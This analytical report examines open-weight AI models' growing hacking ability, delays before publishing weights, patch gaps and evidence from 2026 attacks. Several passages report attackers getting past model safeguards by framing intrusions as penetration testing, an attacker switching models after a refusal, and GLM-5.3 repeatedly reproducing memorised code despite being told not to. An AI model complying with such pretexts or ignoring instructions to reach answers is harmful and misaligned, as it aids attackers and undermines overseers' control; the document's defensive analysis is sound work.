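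More reports may only make the maintainer's job harder. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed as minor ones. Anthropic now offers a scanner on request, which gives maintainers some control over when reports arrive, but they still have to sort the results. Its Defender Advantage Fund will also give $35 million in credits to organisations that patch open-source software or automate the work, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits pay for computing, but many maintainers are short of time. Paying someone to check the reports and write fixes would often help them more than a higher tier of access.

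## Setting the head start before the weights are published

A head start is the time defenders have with a capability, or a warning about it, before it is generally available. A maintainer with dozens of reports to sort needs that time to fix the real flaws before attackers have a model that can find them too. The developer of an open-weight model can provide a head start by letting selected defenders use the model for a while before it publishes the weights. Defenders can also get one by using closed models, because the best of these usually reach a given level of hacking ability months before any open-weight model does. The developer decides how long to hold back its own weights, but nobody sets the lag between closed and open models, which mainly helps people who have access to the closed ones.

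### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had made by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Z.ai reported 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

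Z.ai gave selected security partners access first. It said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its safety assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't a neutral observer.

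Z.ai also promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers the model for defensive work, under a programme called Open Source Shield. According to Axios, maintainers could have a GLM model scan their public code as well. This suits maintainers who have no time to run a model themselves, but someone still has to sort the results, as with Anthropic's scanner. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes an earlier search for new flaws in open-source code that produced 759 crashes. People checked them by hand and confirmed nine new flaws.

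Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws. By noze's count, on 18 August it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them rated critical or high severity. Only 53 were public. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the same number for the announcement. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders keep the details private while projects prepare fixes. The ledger doesn't show what GLM-5.3 can do alone, because one security company, Clouditera, submitted 56% of the entries, and university laboratories and other firms submitted many of the rest.

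So when the two weeks began, about 2% of the flaws were public. Maintainers may have fixed more than that, since they can repair a flaw before anyone announces it. But an attacker who downloaded the model could search the same projects and might find some of the same flaws.

Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, and noze expected the same for GLM-5.3, although Z.ai hadn't named a licence at launch. Such a licence puts no pressure on anyone to join Z.ai's trusted-access programme, meant to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. The model card later showed more than 410,000 downloads in one month.

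The delay covered only the weights. During the two weeks, people could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding subscriptions, which started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An attacker could subscribe too, but Z.ai could see the requests and close the account. A bank that couldn't send its code outside its own network had to wait for the weights.

Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with no announced safety delay. People had been trying the model on several platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence in the same week that it confirmed the model's identity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported this while the larger model's weights were still to come. Flash has less than half as many parameters as the larger model, but it built the $20.40 exploit in Anthropic's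 test, so delaying only the larger model protected defenders less than the announcement suggested.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders. Its tests of GLM-5.2 gave two different estimates of that lag. On 70 short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which the institute thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives the second result less weight because it had fewer long tests. A model with the necessary hacking skill may also stall in long tests because it loses track of its plan. In the institute's tests of models from 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

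CAISI estimated GLM-5.3's lag at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using an index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios set by the testing company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) says that Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models from GPT-5.2 onwards. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, which would imply a lag of roughly eight months.

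These estimates differ partly because they cover different models, but mostly because the lag depends on the test. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which was only about four months older, in Anthropic's run of ExploitBench. That test alone would give a short lag, while an average over many tests can give a longer one. The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations, so an estimate that counts only models on general sale measures the lag from a different date.

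Memorised code also complicates the results. In one set of tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't clearly favour open or closed models, but it makes such tests a poorer guide to how well a model finds new flaws.

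A lag can also close much faster for one skill than for others. In July, British and American government testers ran Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. A month later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which produced complete exploits in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. A software maker that had relied on the July result would have had a few weeks to change its plans.

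Open models are closer to closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. A bank planning its security work should probably assume a lag of about four months for hacking too. If the true lag is seven months, the bank will have hurried some repairs unnecessarily, but that does less harm than finishing them too late.

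Only some banks get those four months. The first members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview from 7 April, 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Members who joined in June had less than three months, and organisations outside the project had to rely on fixes made by others.

### The gap between a fix and an update

Publishing a fix for a security flaw can help attackers. Many open-source projects add the fix to their public code before users receive it in an update, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what the flaw was. The delay between the public fix and the update is called the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take considerable skill and time, or access to a closed model that was good at hacking.

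In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (October 2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether an open-weight model could now do this. They aimed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited money. For each version of Firefox, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. They ran the tests offline.

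The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and none of the companies that ran the model for them, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work. The attacks took place after the weights were public, so they don't show what Z.ai's service would have blocked in August. But if attackers can use a hosted model while its weights are withheld, the defenders' head start depends heavily on such blocks.

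The figure of $1,000 leaves out most of the spending. The Firefox work cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and building the offline environment. An attacker would have some of these costs too, though a group that shared its tools would pay them only once. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Google Chrome without success. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have worked.

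A public fix wasn't always enough to break into Firefox, either, because attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, adds that a criminal with a working exploit still has to get people to visit a harmful page.

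Even with these limits, the experiment changes what a delay before publishing weights has to achieve. Suppose Z.ai's partners find 50 serious flaws in a popular project and its maintainers put all the fixes into public code on day 13. If the weights come out on day 14 and the update reaches users on day 30, attackers have more than two weeks to use a capable model, with the public fixes showing them where to look. The delay would then protect users less than its length suggests. Developers should therefore count a flaw as dealt with only when the update has reached users.

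Software makers can shorten the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out, and moving them from test versions to the main release more quickly. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but the fastest attack took only 12 hours. Makers of closed software have some protection because outsiders can't read their code. But Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from finished Windows programs, and open-weight models may learn to do this too.

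### What a delay buys

The value of a delay depends on how fast organisations install fixes. Suppose that a fix is ready on the first day, and that in every 30 days organisations repair half of the systems that are still exposed. After *t* days, the share they have repaired is

1 − 0.5^(*t*/30)

This gives 28% for a 14-day delay and 94% for a 120-day delay. The table also includes faster and slower repairs. All the speeds are invented, but the first could describe software that updates itself, and the last could describe a hospital that depends on its suppliers.

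| Time to repair half of the exposed systems | 14-day delay | 30-day delay | 60-day delay | 120-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75% | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 28% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 90 days | 10% | 21% | 37% | 60% |

A fix is rarely ready on the first day. If confirming the flaw and writing the fix take ten days, a 14-day delay leaves only four days for installing it. At the middle speed, organisations then repair 9% of systems before the weights are published. With a 120-day delay, the same ten days lower the share of systems repaired only from 94% to 92%. For a short delay to be useful, a developer should therefore give its partners access well before the public announcement.

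Each extra month of delay also adds less protection than the one before. At the middle speed, defenders protect 50% of systems in the first 30 days, another 25% in the next 30, and only 6% in the fourth month. Reaching 90% takes about 100 days, or about 300 days at the slowest speed. No open-weight developer is likely to wait 300 days for hospitals, so hospitals need help repairing their systems faster. By this formula, doubling the speed of repairs protects as many systems as doubling the delay, and it continues to help after the weights are published.

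Open-weight models' lag behind closed models can help defenders more than the developer's delay in publishing the weights. At the middle patching speed, an early Glasswing member that found a flaw on the first day had 143 days, enough to fix 96% of the affected systems. An organisation that first heard of the flaw when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 had time to fix 28%.

### Choosing the length, and counting the cost

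People disagree about whether a delay is needed. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in that view. Lambert, who generally favours open models, wrote about a month after the weights came out that little seemed to have changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. By the end of October, after a run of serious flaws and reported attacks, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

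Delaying publication of the weights is most justified when a model can do something harmful that no published model can. GLM-5.3 met this test because it was far better than other open-weight models at building exploits. A model that only matches what people can already download adds little risk, so delaying it mostly inconveniences its users.

After that, the length of the head start should depend on how fast the affected software gets its updates and on whether defenders are using the time. Two weeks may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but it is far too short for network equipment that technicians update by hand. Waiting longer achieves nothing if the developer has no partners, has warned no projects and is running no tests.

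Voice cloning needs a different calculation because a software patch can't help customers recognize a fake voice. The makers of a bank's voice detector need sample clips from the new speech model and time to retrain the detector and test it on phone lines. A few weeks might be enough. After that, a longer delay gives the bank little extra protection.

Z.ai set the length of its head start, two weeks, in advance. A fixed date is easy to understand and hard to extend quietly, but it doesn't depend on what the partners find. A developer could instead promise to publish 30 days after updates for 90% of the serious flaws have reached most users, and no later than day 120. The deadline would keep a few slow projects from blocking the release indefinitely. It would also mean publishing while some people were still exposed, and the developer should say so beforehand.

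Much of the harm from delaying publication falls on defenders who need a private copy, such as banks with confidential code and hospitals with patient records. Outside researchers have to wait too. Anthropic, for example, could test an altered copy of GLM-5.3 only because Z.ai had published the weights. A developer could send the weights to a few trusted testers early, but they might leak.

A delay's effect on the developer is less clear. While it holds the weights back, customers who want the model have to use its service, so it may earn more. But running that service is expensive, and many customers choose an open-weight developer because they want to download the model. A 120-day delay would be particularly hard on a developer that is losing money, as Z.ai is. The analyst Robert Lea, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), called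 Z.ai's commercial position completely unsustainable. If Moonshot had delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 120 days, the model would have been about seven months behind the closed frontier when published, by Raschka's measure, instead of three.

### When a rival publishes first

A head start ends when anyone publishes a comparable model. If a developer plans to wait 120 days but a rival publishes on day 30, organisations working at the middle speed will have repaired 50% of systems by then, instead of the 94% they would have repaired by day 120.

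Suppose four rivals each have an independent 10% chance of publishing a comparable model in any month. The chance that none publishes one is 81% over half a month and 19% over four months. A rival will therefore probably publish before a long delay is over, though the time until then is still useful.

Events after August give a rough idea of how a 120-day head start could have worked. Z.ai would have withheld GLM-5.3's weights until 12 December, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, day 82. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. From 4 November, withholding the weaker model would have achieved little. But organisations could have repaired 85% of systems by then, about three times as many as in two weeks.

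A developer in this position should check that the rival's model matches its own before giving up the delay. General test scores aren't enough to show this. In July, Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading closed models on popular tests but was far behind them at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If the rival's model does match, waiting longer mainly keeps the newer model from defenders.

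Moonshot did not clearly follow Z.ai's example. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after offering the model through its own service on 23 October, but it had left a gap of about the same length in July, when it announced Kimi K3 in the middle of the month and published the weights on the 27th. According to Forkast, British and American government testers released their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the weights were published, which gave defenders a short public warning. The new elements in Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 were its stated reason for waiting and the help it offered projects in the meantime. Accounts of the Kimi K3.1 Pro release say that Moonshot promised the November date at launch, and they don't mention early access for security partners.

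Moonshot took a different precaution and removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the company's own test of hard hacking problems, the published model solved 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. Unlike the protection from a delay, this reduction continues after release, although someone with suitable data might train the ability back in. The reduction was also small, and the filtered model was still stronger at hacking than GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had held back and which solved 57.1% of the same problems.

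Developers would lose less by waiting if they all waited. They could agree that anyone whose model beats every published model on a shared set of hacking tests will give defenders at least 30 days with it before publishing the weights. Getting every developer to join would be hard, and even one that stays out can end the head start the others give defenders.

Without such an agreement, defenders can expect about two weeks' notice at most, judging by Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A bank can prepare by working out now which of its systems face the internet, who may approve an emergency update, and how to install one within days. It should start its response when a developer announces the model, because it may not receive a list of the flaws before the weights are published.

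## Judging whether defenders or attackers gained more

A bank that prepared for GLM-5.3 in August and had a breach in October can't tell from the dates whether the published weights made any difference. The attackers may have used another model or guessed a default password. To judge a release, a developer or regulator has to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without it.

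### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that an open release adds beyond what attackers could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
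4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to voice-cloning scams, and found that six left steps incomplete. Some of these researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but the steps are useful to either side.

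Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used other search tools for years, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone.

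The first judgement, from February 2024, was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Attackers have since used open-weight models in real break-ins.

The six steps don't settle whether to release a model. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, they don't weigh the added risk against the benefits or count the cost of withholding the model. For that, a developer also has to estimate what the release does for defence:

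net benefit to security = harm that defenders prevent with the release − harm that attackers add with it

### How the baseline changes the answer

As an invented example, suppose phone fraudsters steal £2.0 million a year from a bank's customers after a new open-weight speech model comes out. The bank's estimate of how much the model added to these losses depends on what it compares that figure with.

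| Baseline | Yearly fraud in that case | Fraud added | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voice cloning at all | £1.0 million | £1.0 million | What has voice cloning done? |
| Closed cloning services only | £1.6 million | £0.4 million | What has publishing speech models done? |
| Closed services and older open models | £1.9 million | £0.1 million | What did this release do? |

A developer deciding whether to release one model needs the last row, because the older models would stay online even if the new one were withheld. A regulator considering a rule for all speech models needs the middle row, where the added fraud is four times as large, at £400,000. If sample clips from the new model helped the bank stop £150,000 of fraud, this release did slightly more good than harm. But the regulator couldn't compare that £150,000 with the £400,000, because it leaves out the help that the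 older open models gave detector makers.

Looking only at the last row has a weakness that Tse and colleagues point out. Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. If each of 12 releases raises losses by 5%, losses end up at

1.05^12 = 1.80

times their original level, an increase of 80%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

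Closed models also carry risks. In September 2025, attackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government used its closed Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. They tricked the model by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, and it carried out 80% to 90% of the work, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the victims. A fair comparison with open-weight models accounts for jailbreaks and stolen accounts on closed models, as well as monitoring.

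### The rise in attacks with AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing software designed for authorised test break-ins, and had caused outages and breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that the attackers mostly looked for default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

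The NCSC said that attackers paired this software with cheap open models or with access to AI services bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks therefore used open-weight models, but the agency did not say how many. In the year to August, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Without a comparable count for the autumn, outsiders can't calculate the size of the rise.

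The best evidence about which models attackers use comes from ARTEX, a free AI-driven penetration testing program that appeared in July. ARTEX has no built-in model, so the user connects one and sets a goal. AI agents then plan the attack and run the tools. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on copies controlled by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. These models were cheap and capable enough, and the FBI saw no sign of safeguards when attackers described the work as a penetration test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

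The security company Check Point could look more closely at ten ARTEX users because they had left their databases exposed. Three of them had set up American models. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the attacker then switched to more permissive Chinese models, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). This is the clearest sign that permissive models helped attackers, since at least one continued with another model after a refusal.

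These campaigns had uneven results. One used $700 to $1,500 worth of AI to collect more than 300 certificates for signing iPhone apps, three of which were usable, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). Another targeted cryptocurrency businesses for four days and earned nothing, partly because the agents sometimes mistook a routine server reply for a successful theft.

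A Chinese espionage group did better. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the group used the ARTEX framework, mainly with DeepSeek, to target more than 200 organisations in under two weeks. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them. A person directed the work throughout.

Some attackers combined open and closed models. An attacker who stole data from South Korean financial institutions relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but also ran Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). Amazon found another group that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for further thefts, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

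An attack that uses an open-weight model may not depend on the weights being public. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, and accounts of these attacks generally name the model but don't establish where it ran. If the attackers used that service, a closed model with the same price and equally weak safeguards would have worked just as well. Stronger safeguards on the service would then have helped more than withholding the weights, at least until the attackers moved to another host.

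The timing doesn't settle the cause either, because a rise since September could reflect ARTEX, which came out in late July, or the GLM-5.3 weights, which came out on 28 August. The FBI's findings suggest that ARTEX mattered more, because attackers mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded in Anthropic's harder test of exploiting flaws, but trying default passwords on thousands of systems doesn't require that skill.

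Price also seems to affect which models attackers use. The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers* reports that the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3, which the firm believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 303 breach reports in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from about 10 a day to about 52, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, including the banks and phone companies most concerned with voice fraud.

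A second count shows a smaller rise. MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in all of October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's summary of a *Financial Times* report. The two counts may differ partly because one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, each of which may file its own report.

*Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, says many of the breaches are probably the work of people using AI. It doesn't name a model, so Japan's figures can't be used to judge the effect of open weights. An analyst quoted by TRT Haber found that Japan had about half as many incidents per person as the United States from January to September, and 43% more in October. Attackers can use the same downloaded model against either country, so a new model alone wouldn't explain why Japan overtook the United States.

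### The PHP flaws

In October, maintainers fixed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it. On 11 August, a researcher at the security company Calif found a way to exploit it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, 2026). Google's security company Wiz also found flaws using in-house models (Sundararajan, *Black October*). Open-weight models played no known part in the discovery.

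The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's discovery. It was released a day earlier than planned because details had leaked. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Nobody has established which models the attackers used, if any.

Accounts of the damage conflict. Amazon said the flaw was "now being broadly exploited in the wild", but the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October. The flaws caused disruption even without a break-in, as when the British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while it installed updates.

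*Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test in which the security company Hacktron gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to an isolated but realistic website. The closed Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM-5.3 got the attack working locally but not against the remote target, even after 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first step.

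This one task doesn't show that open models are generally unable to do such work. GLM-5.3 had broken into six versions of Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench but did worse on this task, which is a reason not to rely on any single test.

Hacktron suggests that the gap between open and closed models may be one reason mass attacks didn't follow. Another is that criminals find it hard to make money from much of what they steal. If the first explanation is right, websites were safer in October partly because open models were a few months behind closed ones.

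Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, sees no sign that attackers are exploiting a larger share of known flaws than the usual 5% or 6%. But he said in an interview summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* that the time between a public demonstration of a flaw and its appearance in attack tools has shrunk from one or two months to hours or days. Even if the share stays constant, attackers exploit more flaws in total when AI is finding many more of them.

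### What Irregular's test adds

GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once in a simulated network, and it did not refuse any of the 13. Irregular based the scenarios on real incidents, and the model had to choose a route and recover from failures. In the three it completed, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built connections around the network and coordinated work on several machines, according to Help Net Security.

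A model that completes a scenario once isn't necessarily reliable, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

GLM-5.3's result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, so it added a new ability compared with other downloadable models. Closed models had shown similar progress months earlier, so the change for attackers was that they could now use this ability without a provider watching.

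In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. This makes it less useful to defenders, who need it to follow instructions. For example, a hospital that lets the model work on its network needs to know that it will leave the patient monitors alone when told to.

### The dispute over what the evidence means

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, with potentially severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned in August of faster attacks. Both companies sell closed models and would benefit if customers or governments became wary of open ones.

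The AI writer Nathan Lambert claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level without much visible change.

Lambert partly revised this view on 30 October, after the PHP flaws and several reported attacks. He conceded that he should have defined "fine" and was no longer sure the word suited an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not disaster, and noted that he isn't a cybersecurity expert.

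Brockman and Lambert both expect faster attacks and disagree mainly about how much harm will follow. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. Events in the autumn look closer to the first, which supports Lambert's view.

It is weaker support for his claim about April. An April leak would have deprived the first Glasswing members of the head start they had before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Attackers also seem to have relied mostly on models weaker than GLM-5.3. The autumn therefore suggests that defenders could cope with an open model of roughly this ability after months of preparation, but doesn't show what would have happened without that preparation. Anthropic's warning is also hard to test, because it gave neither a date nor a measure of "severe".

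Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, then argued that open tools help defenders because systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face hosts open models, so its business benefits when people use them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. SaferAI is a nonprofit and sells no rival model, but its focus on AI risk may incline it towards caution.

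Delangue is right that a defence costs almost nothing to copy. But each organisation still has to install it, and Papadatos is more convincing about speed. The history of ARTEX supports him. Its developer meant it for authorised testing, but criminals were using it within weeks.

The search company Censys found 1,465 computers with exposed ARTEX consoles, of which 155 also ran other tools common in attacks, according to TechRadar. Some of the others may belong to legitimate testers, and nobody has counted the weaknesses those testers fixed. The public record will tend to make any open tool look worse than it is, because victims report break-ins but an organisation that fixed a weakness in time has nothing to report.

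### What to measure

A developer or regulator could narrow these disagreements by tracking five things. Some figures exist for each, but none is complete.

| Measure | What to count | Figures that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days from discovery to a fix, and then until 90% of affected systems have it | 71 days to a fix for PHP; 217 of 5,276 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public register in November | How quickly users installed the fixes |
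| Organisations reached | Those that received a tool or warning and acted on it | 8,500 organisations warned of suspected break-ins by the NCSC in the year to August, according to ITPro | How many acted, and how many were small |
| Attacks stopped | Attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the losses avoided | Cloudflare's count of attempts on PHP; single cases, such as the $1.5 million transfer at a Glasswing bank | How many attempts would have worked |
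| False alarms | Wrong alerts for each real one, and the staff time they take | 19 of 34 analysed reports to curl were not security flaws; test results for voice detectors | Rates in everyday use |
| Attacks traced to the model | Attacks with evidence of the model, its version and where it ran | Check Point's ten exposed databases; the FBI's findings on ARTEX | The share of all attacks in any country |

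Tracing is the hardest of these for open-weight models because private use leaves no record with a provider (De Gregorio, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Closed developers can count at least some misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). An open-weight developer might report no cases only because it couldn't see them.

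Open-weight developers can still collect indirect evidence. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for abuse on comparable hosted services, monitoring modified copies that people publish, and sharing incident reports. Regulators could help by using breach report forms to ask companies which model the attackers used, whether they ran it themselves or through a service, and what the evidence is. The forms need an "unknown" option because companies often won't know.

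To find out whether a defender tool works, a regulator also needs a comparison group. Suppose that half of a country's small banks, chosen at random, get a voice detector this year and the rest get it next year. Average fraud losses fall from £100,000 to £90,000 at the banks with the detector and rise from £100,000 to £130,000 at the others. The estimated effect is

(90,000 − 100,000) − (130,000 − 100,000) = −£40,000

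per bank. Looking only at the banks with the detector would suggest a saving of £10,000. However, if fraudsters avoided those banks and called the others instead, the £40,000 would overstate the benefit, so the regulator should check total losses as well.

Before releasing the weights, developers should publish their baseline and say which results would make them delay the next model. Otherwise, after another autumn like this one, each side could pick the comparison that suits it.
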